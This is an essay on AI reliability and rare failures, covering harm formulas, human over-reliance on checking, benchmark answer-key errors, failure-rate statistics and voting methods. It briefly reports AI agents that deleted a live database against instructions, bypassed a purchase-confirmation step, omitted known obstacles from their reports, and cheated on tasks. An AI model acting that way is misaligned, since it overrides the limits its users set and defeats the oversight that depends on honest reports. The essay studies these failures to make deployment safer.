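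The second of those findings may be less helpful with newer models. Inconsistencies in an explanation can warn readers that an answer is wrong, but a more fluent model may explain a wrong answer without any. Honest statements of uncertainty avoid this problem, but they require a model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong. On one of the Princeton study's benchmarks, some of the newest models had become worse at this.

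### Whether practice teaches people the limits

One reply to all this is that people learn their tools' strengths and weaknesses with use. Most participants in these experiments had only a short session with an unfamiliar system. Someone who uses a model every day learns that it writes good summaries but miscounts the windows in a photograph. People can use AI well without thinking it is like a person, provided they have seen enough of its work.

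This is true of some failures. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same wrong answer about the flag on all three attempts, and a user who noticed that would know not to ask such questions. A model that fails the same easy question once in thirty attempts is much harder to learn about, for the same reason that the erratic agent in the opening example was harder to work with than the fixed one.

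People also learn from practice only when they find out they were wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but it made them 19% slower. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

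Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily help either. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. This was a correlation in a single session, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, but it counts against the idea that familiarity with AI is enough for accurate self-judgment.

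Even users who have learned a model's limits correctly have to relearn them, because the limits change with each release. In September 2025, models misread seven clocks in eight, so a user was right not to trust them with the task. A year later, the best model read two clocks in three correctly. The lesson from METR's experiment with programmers also went out of date. In February 2026, METR reported that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, though the new measurements were unreliable because so many developers now avoided working without AI.

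Reliability can also get worse from one version to the next. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, so an office that had learned to trust those reports would have to start checking them again.

Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish each model's strengths and weaknesses, and build models that warn users when a request falls in a weak area. They concede that this information might confuse people, and the consultants' briefing suggests that general advice isn't enough. A specific warning at the moment of use, such as "this model misreads one clock in three", would probably help more, but developers can give one only for weaknesses that someone has already measured.

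Users may never discover a model's rarer failures before a new model replaces it. If a model gets a task wrong once in 50 attempts, a person needs about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure. At one attempt per working day, that takes about seven months, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after two months.

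## Why accidents can increase as failures become rarer

Someone who has used a model for months without seeing it fail has good reason to give it more work and check less of it. Both changes can outweigh the improvement in the model. The expected harm from an AI system over a given period is

tasks × failure rate × share of failures not caught × average harm per uncaught failure.

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them wrong. If staff catch 90% of the errors and each remaining one costs $50 on average, the expected cost is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × $50, or $500 a month. The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues calculate also multiplies frequency by severity, but it covers only the agent's behaviour on each task. The people using the agent determine how many tasks it gets and how many of its mistakes are caught.

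Better average performance lowers the failure rate but can raise the other three factors. A company may give a better agent more tasks, check fewer of its results, and let it make payments that it previously only drafted. The table shows an invented example of the first two changes.

| Stage | Tasks | Failure rate | Failures | Caught | Uncaught failures | Per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
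| Early | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 95% | 5 | 50 |
| Middle | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 60% | 80 | 40 |
| Late | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 20% | 8 | 0.8 |

Between the early and middle stages, the failure rate falls by a factor of 10. But the agent does 20 times as many tasks, and the share of failures that nobody catches grows eightfold, from 5% to 40%. Uncaught failures therefore increase by a factor of 20 × 8 / 10 = 16. Total harm rises whenever the other three factors together grow by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks.

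Between the middle and late stages, the failure rate falls a hundredfold, while the number of tasks grows only fivefold and the uncaught share only doubles. The uncaught share can't exceed 100%, so even if nobody checked anything in the late stage, there would be just 10 accidents. Total harm could be higher than in the middle stage only if the average accident were more than ten times as bad.

The last column shows that each task becomes safer at every stage, so 80 accidents are not necessarily worse than 5. Suppose people used to do the other 19,000 tasks and made an uncaught mistake on 1% of them. They would have caused 190 accidents, for a total of 195 with the agent's 5. Once the agent does everything, the total falls to 80, even though accidents involving AI have increased sixteenfold. If nobody did those 19,000 tasks before, the total rises by 75, and the company has to weigh those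 accidents against the value of the extra work.

### When checking stops being worth the effort

Sometimes a company removes the check deliberately. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, where a person approves the output before it takes effect, from automation, where nobody does. A coding assistant is augmentation if a programmer reviews its code, while a customer service chatbot is automation. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful with a reviewer but unacceptable without one. If the reviewer catches 95% of the failures, only 0.5% of tasks go wrong. To match that rate without a reviewer, the agent would have to fail 20 times less often.

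Perhaps more often, people check less. Checking is tedious. In an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying its output.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models a recruiter's decision to check an AI's advice about a candidate. The recruiter can accept the advice or spend effort valued at C to find out the right answer. If a correct decision is worth 1, investigating is worthwhile only when the chance that the advice is wrong is greater than C.

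Suppose C is 0.1. A recruiter whose AI has a 15% chance of being wrong about each candidate always investigates, so no errors get through. If that chance falls to 5%, the recruiter stops investigating, all of the AI's errors get through, and 5% of decisions are wrong. If it falls further to 1%, only 1% of decisions are wrong. As in the staged example, the share of wrong decisions first rises and then falls as the AI improves.

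At a 5% error rate, the recruiter in this model has good reason to skip the check, because checking loses 0.1 and skipping loses only 0.05 on average. Skipping checks becomes a problem when someone else bears the loss. A clerk who skips a tedious check on a benefit claim saves a few minutes, but the claimant may lose a month's income.

To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select the candidates who were good at mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others got AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and were told roughly how accurate the AI was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The results below are estimates from the other 32, adjusted for differences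 between the recruiters.

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 seconds | – |
| 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their accuracy differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a measure that accounted for how confident they were in each decision, but this result was only borderline significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people spend less time checking a better AI, but weak evidence that their decisions get worse.

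The table can also be used to estimate roughly how many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught. Recruiters with the 75% AI disagreed with it on 47 of every 100 applications and were about as accurate as it was, so they must have been right in about half of those disagreements, which means they caught about 24 of its 25 errors. By the same reasoning, recruiters with the 85% AI caught about 8 of its 15 errors. Catching 95% of errors is hard to believe for people who got more than a quarter of the applications wrong without help, so the measure of following the AI may not reflect exactly how often recruiters followed it. If the estimates are right, the drop from 95% to about half would fit the theory well.

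Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same data and would remove the recruiters from a simple prediction task like this one. The 85% AI would have done far better alone than the recruiters who used it, because they overruled so much of its good advice. The harm formula leaves out the errors that checking can add.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The recruiters' instructions gave different percentages for the two AIs, but they also described the better one as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", so nobody can tell which change mattered. Collins is more optimistic that the result for time would replicate.

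### Looking for something that is rarely there

Even people who keep checking miss more when there is less to find. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Half of them showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that cancers made up only about 1% of the workload. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

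The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so rarity may not account for the whole difference. But laboratory studies that change only how often a target appears show the same pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, although smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that publication bias may have inflated the figure. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell targets from everything else.

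The shift was larger when people learned after every attempt whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Someone reviewing an AI's reports often gets no feedback, so the laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count milder cases as targets. A reviewer who seldom finds a serious bug might begin to flag trivial ones.

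These effects are usually too small to cancel out an improvement in the system. If half of an AI's reports contain an error and a reviewer misses 12% of those errors, 6% of all reports have an uncaught error. If 1% of reports contain an error and the reviewer misses 30% of those, 0.3% of all reports have an uncaught error. The reviewer is two and a half times as likely to miss an error, but errors are 50 times rarer.

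When targets are extremely rare, a large drop in their frequency may bring only a small drop in the number of misses. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At those detection rates, an item that appears in 1% of searches is missed in 8 searches out of 10,000, and an item that appears in 0.15% of searches is missed in about 11. The real figure for the rarest items was below 11, because all of them appeared in less than 0.15% of searches.

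Adding a second reviewer may not help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce misses, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked mixed in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms. Later experiments reduced misses by planting known targets and telling people whether they had found them, but mainly for the kind of target that was planted. This could limit the method's use in reviewing AI output, because a company can plant only the kinds of error it has already thought of.

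Some of the misses may be due to haste. In one set of laboratory searches, people caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. Reviewers can do the same if they can reopen a report after approving it, but not if their approval immediately sends a payment.

### Taking over from automation

Engineers worried about this long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial plant can make its human operators more important, because they are left with the tasks the designers could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

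Bainbridge argued, citing experiments from around 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Operators who only watch also lose the skills they need to take over. They usually take over when something is wrong with the plant, so the job is harder than it was before automation. Bainbridge noted concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. The same could happen in a software company where experienced programmers review an agent's code but new employees have never written much code themselves. Bainbridge concluded that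 the most successful automated systems, which people rarely need to correct, may require the greatest investment in training.

When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more information, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent that leaves obstacles out of its reports, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes did, makes its failures hard to notice.

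Bainbridge's paper contains few measurements, but later experiments support much of its argument. A meta-analysis of 18 of these experiments ranked automated systems by how much of the work they did and correlated the rankings with people's performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed and people had to do the task by hand.

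The trade-off was much stronger, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments where the more automated system chose an action instead of only analysing information. By analogy, a manager might find it easier to take over from an AI agent that summarises complaints than from one that decides who gets a refund.

These figures show the direction of the effect better than its size, because the meta-analysis counted only whether each difference was statistically significant. Most of the experiments used students. The experiments also measured what happened after the automation stopped working altogether. That is hard to overlook, whereas a language model that fails usually keeps producing plausible text. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental findings like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as essentially unpredictable.

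Another AI model could do the checking without getting bored, but most of the AI graders in CoworkerBench also missed many failures.

### Incidents with agents

The best-known accidents with AI agents and chatbots involve changes in different parts of the formula. In July 2025, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database (one in live use), although its instructions forbade this. The main change was in the harm per failure, because the assistant had access to the real data. The same command would have done little damage on a disposable copy.

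OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's authorisation. OpenAI had designed the agent to ask for confirmation to guard against this risk, but it bypassed that step, so the user had no chance to catch the mistake. Rabanser and colleagues list this case as an example of an agent that seemed capable in its developer's own assessments and then failed in use.

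New York City's chatbot for businesses gave advice that would have been illegal to follow. According to Princeton University, ten journalists asked it the same question and got different, incorrect answers. The failure was common, at least for that question. It was serious because the city offered the chatbot to the public and nobody read its answers before business owners did.

The cost of a failure can also rise for the organisation that uses the system. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for incorrect information its chatbot had given a customer.

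More failures of this kind may spread as companies connect agents to each other. If one agent enters a wrong price in a product list, the agents that write quotes, orders and invoices may all copy it. Researchers at Princeton University warn that in such chains, one inconsistent output can cause many related failures whose origin is hard to trace.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these incidents alone, because we would also need to know how many times agents did similar work without an accident. Suppose newspapers report 10 deleted databases one year and 30 the next, while the number of coding sessions grows from 1 million to 10 million. Reported accidents have tripled, but the rate has fallen from 10 per million sessions to 3. The number of reports could also rise because journalists have become more interested, or fall because companies keep accidents quiet.

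A single incident can show that a safeguard is inadequate, even if we don't know how many times the system was used without one. The Replit case shows that telling an agent not to delete a database doesn't reliably prevent it from doing so. A company can justify removing an agent's permission to delete live data without knowing how often such deletions happen.

### Why flying became safer

Commercial flying became much safer in the decades when autopilots and flight computers came to do more of the work. So better automation doesn't necessarily cause more accidents, even when it makes people worse at taking control.

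Automation can weaken pilots' skills and still reduce accidents, as an invented example shows. Suppose pilots flying by hand have 10 accidents per million flights. Automation reduces accidents in routine flight to 1 per million but breaks down on 100 flights in every million. Pilots in good practice would crash on 1 of those 100 flights, but pilots who have lost practice because of automation crash on 2. Total accidents fall from 10 to 3 per million flights, even though the loss of skill has doubled the danger of a breakdown.

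Automation is only partly responsible for aviation's safety record, since engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also improved. Aviation introduced automation under conditions that most uses of AI lack.

Manufacturers must show that an aircraft system meets regulators' failure limits before it enters service. Flight-critical software must behave the same way every time under the same conditions. A company can deploy an AI agent after a few successful demonstrations, and the agent may handle an identical request differently the next day.

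Aircraft systems also have a limited job, so regulators know roughly what a sensor will encounter and can require tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. Nobody can list everything customers might ask a general-purpose agent to do. Car manufacturers face a milder version of this problem, and they have a safety standard for cases where every component works as designed but the vehicle still does something unsafe. An agent that misunderstands an ambiguous request fails in much the same way.

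Aviation also learns from near misses. Crews can report mistakes anonymously to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects the reports in a standard form. Princeton University credits the system with enormous gains in safety, but gives no figures, and proposes a similar system for AI. Each report would record the type of failure, such as an inconsistent result or misplaced confidence. If one airline's AI booking agent issued double refunds, other airlines could find out before their own agents did the same.

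Such reports would be most useful if the systems stayed the same, but AI models change every few months, and lessons about one may not apply to the next. Researchers at Princeton University recommend retesting agents at regular intervals, partly because newer models are not always more reliable.

Companies can create some of aviation's conditions for narrower uses of AI. A bank might limit an agent to answering questions about balances and replacing lost cards, record every error, and retest the agent whenever the model changes. If the bank then lets the agent approve loans, it loses much of that protection, because its tests and error records don't cover loan approvals.

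## How rare failures are measured

A bank might test its agent on 300 requests to replace a lost card and see no failures. That doesn't show that the agent never fails, only that it probably doesn't fail often. If the agent has a chance p of failing on each request, and the requests are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution to

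(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The *rule of three* is that after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The bank's limit is therefore 1%. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails at most once in a million requests, the bank would need 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failed. Most benchmarks have a few hundred tasks. An agent that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of a perfect score on 300 tasks.

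### When trials are not independent

The Princeton study planned five runs of each of its 26 airline tasks, or 130 runs in all. An agent that never failed would have an upper limit of about 2.3%. (No agent came close to that. The best accuracy on Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* is 83.1%.)

Even 2.3% is too optimistic, because five runs of the same refund request are not independent. If a task always ended the same way, five runs would provide no more information than one, and the limit from 26 trials would be about 11%. The real limit is between the two, depending on how much runs of the same task vary.

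Different tasks can also share a cause of failure. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents each had to decide which of the same 2,737 warnings from a code security scanner were false alarms. All four were wrong about 574 of them, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the shared errors came from one software project, but with that project excluded, the overlap was still almost five times the expected number.

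Shared errors also make systems fail together more often than multiplying their separate error rates would predict. If an agent and a separate checker each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases. Testing each on a few thousand cases would then replace a test with millions. For the four agents in *Taxi*, however, multiplying the error rates would have underestimated their joint failures by a factor of nearly five.

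### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

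Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. An estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer to measure because they would cause fewer deaths per mile.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not collect this evidence before selling the cars. Ten years later, Waymo has nearly collected it with robotaxis already in service. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that they have covered 271 million miles without a driver. At the 2013 fatality rate, about three people would have died over that distance with humans driving, so even one or two deaths in robotaxi crashes would leave the comparison unsettled.

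Failures are much easier to measure when they are more common. An independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covered only about 50 million miles. It found that the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over the distance studied, that is about 64 crashes instead of about 200, a difference too large to be chance.

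A message on an engineering mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as a complete unknown. Engineers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so a more realistic question is how much test driving adds to the evidence they already have.

Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a safeguard works perfectly and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 1,000 uses. After 3,000 uses without a failure, the chance that it is faulty falls from 10% to about 0.6%. This is a much stronger conclusion than the rule of three allows, but it depends on the initial 90% and leaves out faults the engineer hasn't thought of. For example, a fault that appears once in a million uses would almost certainly not have shown up yet.

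### Wrong answer keys

Larger tests don't help if the answer key is wrong more often than the model. If the key is wrong on a share w of the questions and the model on a share e, the measured failure rate is roughly

w + (1 − w)e,

since a right answer fails whenever the key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong. A model that cuts its real errors from 1% to 0.1% then raises its score from 94.1% to 94.9%, or by fewer than three questions in 300. A perfect model would score 95%.

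The answer key for the airline tasks in τ-bench was far worse. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists corrections to 24 of the 50 tasks. In one, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel it. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed. For other tasks, the key accepted only one of several valid solutions.

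The instructions were also unclear in 31 of the 50 tasks. Some customers asked to pay with "the credit card" when they had two on file, and the benchmark accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that these problems limited scores to about 70%. They then corrected the keys and clarified the instructions.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
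| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. Clearer instructions probably made some tasks easier too, so wrong keys don't account for the whole increase.

Some of the corrections are debatable. In one task, a customer says someone at the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. The correction changed the expected action in the answer key from leaving the booking alone to canceling it, though a cautious airline might want its agent to refuse. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares this audit with three others of the same tasks, one by people and two by AI models.

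Wrong answer keys also distort other measurements. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that solves a task and reports that it is confident looks overconfident if its answer is wrongly marked incorrect. When they left out the 24 faulty tasks, calibration improved more than any other measure.

Graders can also pass work that is wrong. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* (ddkang) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench tasks. *Veritas* (2026) tested the grader of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, on slightly wrong results and found that it caught an average of 53% of them on one group of tasks. If a grader misses half of all failures, a clean record on 300 tasks puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%. Cheating that reviewers overlook, as in METR's long tasks, has the same effect.

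### Simple questions with clean keys

Developers usually retire a benchmark when scores reach 90–95%, because they assume the remaining errors are mostly due to flaws in the benchmark. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, using samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected errors in the benchmarks' answers and removed badly written questions. They call the revised sets *platinum benchmarks*, on which a reliable model should score 100%.

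The table gives four of them. The third column is the share of all the models' original errors that were due to the benchmark itself. The fourth shows the remaining errors of the best model overall, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. The last is the 95% upper limit on o1's error rate if the questions are a fair sample.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | Errors due to the benchmark | o1's errors | Upper limit |
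|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp (one-step arithmetic) | 150 | 90% | 0 | 2% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 273 | 77% | 0 | 1.1% |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 274 | 48% | 2 | 2.3% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 195 | 10% | 5 | about 5% |

The assumption was mostly right for one-step arithmetic but mostly wrong for pronouns. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee. On one-step arithmetic, o1 made no errors, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of one in 50.

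Once the researchers could trust that an error was real, they could look for similar ones. In one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737, and rounded up to 738 buses. The researchers generated similar problems and found that the model made this mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. Generating variants of a known failure lets researchers measure rare cases without waiting for them to turn up.

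The cleaning misses a bad question if every model agrees with the faulty answer key. More capable models made fewer errors in the study, with GPT-4o averaging 2.4% and its smaller version 6.9%.

Those models are now about two years old, but newer ones still get some easy questions wrong, as Google DeepMind's exam with the steaming mugs showed.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened

A test that records only success or failure discards information. An agent may refuse a dangerous request on every attempt so far and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this chance for each request in a small test, then uses the highest values to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set of requests.

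They measure the chance, p, either by sampling many responses to the same request or by calculating the probability the model gives to a particular bad response. They then convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln(share of requests that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

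The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test of 1,000 requests and the rest from the extended line. Each tenfold increase in requests along the line multiplies ln p by the same factor, which is two thirds in this example.

| Number of requests | Chance of failure on the worst one |
|---|---|
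| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

Running each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have revealed nothing.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, with requests for dangerous information and with multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. For the dangerous information, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

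The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In a smaller and more realistic trial, where the researchers sampled whole responses, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

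The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it under distribution shift, and they note that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. The method can also fail without a shift. Suppose one request in 100,000 mentions a discontinued currency, and the agent always pays those refunds twice. A test of 1,000 requests has a 1% chance of including one. Otherwise, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary requests, and the line fitted to them does not account for the currency problem.

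Rare failures are also expensive to measure in agents. Estimating a small chance of failure may take hundreds of runs per task, and simulating a day of office work costs much more per run than generating a short answer.

### Compared with people

People fail at trivial tasks too. They mistype numbers they have just read and put letters in the wrong envelopes. METR's Alexander Barry took a rough error rate of 1 in 200 to 1 in 100 from research on human reliability. At that rate, a clerk who copies 10,000 addresses would get about 50 to 100 of them wrong.

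This makes some comparisons practical. To show that an agent fails no more than once in 200 attempts, a company needs about 600 trials without a failure, not 3 million. But it should compare the agent with the whole process it would replace. If a second clerk catches nine in ten errors, an error gets through only once in 1,000 to 2,000 addresses, and the company needs up to 6,000 trials without a failure to show that the agent is as reliable.

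The comparison can also depend on how severe the failures are. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure corresponds to about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's advantage is therefore at least as large for the most serious crashes as for injury crashes in general, whereas a lag in reliability on rare failures would make it smaller.

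An agent with the same failure rate as a clerk may cause more trouble if its failures are less predictable. Offices have designed their checks around human slips, such as swapped digits and missing signatures, and an agent's mistakes may look different. Copies of one model may also all fail on the same cases. If one clerk can't handle a request, the customer can try another, but if the request is among the 0.5% of requests that a model always gets wrong, every copy will fail.

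## Ways of making failures rarer

If a model's errors vary from run to run, a user can run it several times and take the most common answer. Suppose each attempt at a yes-or-no question has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The majority of three attempts is wrong if two or all three of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Taking the majority answer from three attempts cuts a 10% error rate to 2.8% if the errors are independent. But if a model always fails on 5% of questions, voting can't bring its error rate below 5%. The table compares two models that each get 10% of single attempts wrong. One makes only independent errors, and the other always fails on 5% of questions and makes independent errors on the rest.

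| Attempts | All errors independent | 5% of questions always fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% |

When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't undo an action, so the vote has to happen before it acts. For example, an office could apply the vote to a draft payment before sending it.

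Voting does harm when a wrong answer is the most popular one. If a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 50% of the time, a vote among 64 attempts is right only about 3% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested this on 198 graduate-level science questions with two small models. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions, but large gains on a few others raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%. Agreement between attempts was also a poor guide to when to trust the vote. Even on the questions where Qwen's attempts agreed most, the winning answer was right only about half the time.

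Those models don't reason at length. In all ten comparisons in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model's reasoning mode was on. So running a reasoning model again is less likely to expose a mistake.

### A million moves without an error

Voting helps most when each step is very small. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that had to produce the whole list of moves themselves nearly always failed beyond five or six disks.

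The researchers split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, they gave a fixed strategy, the current position and the previous move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, which returned the next move and the resulting position. The software kept collecting answers until one had come up three more times than any other, then used that answer as the starting point for the next move.

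If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k),

where k is the required lead. The table assumes that the model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, which is roughly what the researchers measured for short responses.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
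| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The system got every move right. The required lead in votes grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes per move.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. To bring them closer to that, the team discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model had become confused. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Without these rules, the first two answers for a move were both wrong more often than chance would explain. Even with the rules, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

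The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each move depends on a short description of the current position, has one right answer, and is about as hard as any other. The software can also compare answers by exact match, and a wrong vote costs nothing because no disk moves until the vote is over. (A short program can solve the puzzle too. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test long chains of model calls, not because it needed a new solution.)

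Few office tasks have all these properties. An agent planning a product launch has to work out what the steps are, and two good plans will never match word for word. A single bad step can also make the method fail. If the model gets that step right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three lowers its chance of getting it right to 23%.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Asking several different models the same question should reduce errors if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public collections of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection and 42% in the other, compared with 33% and 13% for random guesses. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025)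 compared 130 models using a measure that allows for agreement by chance. Both studies found that stronger models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

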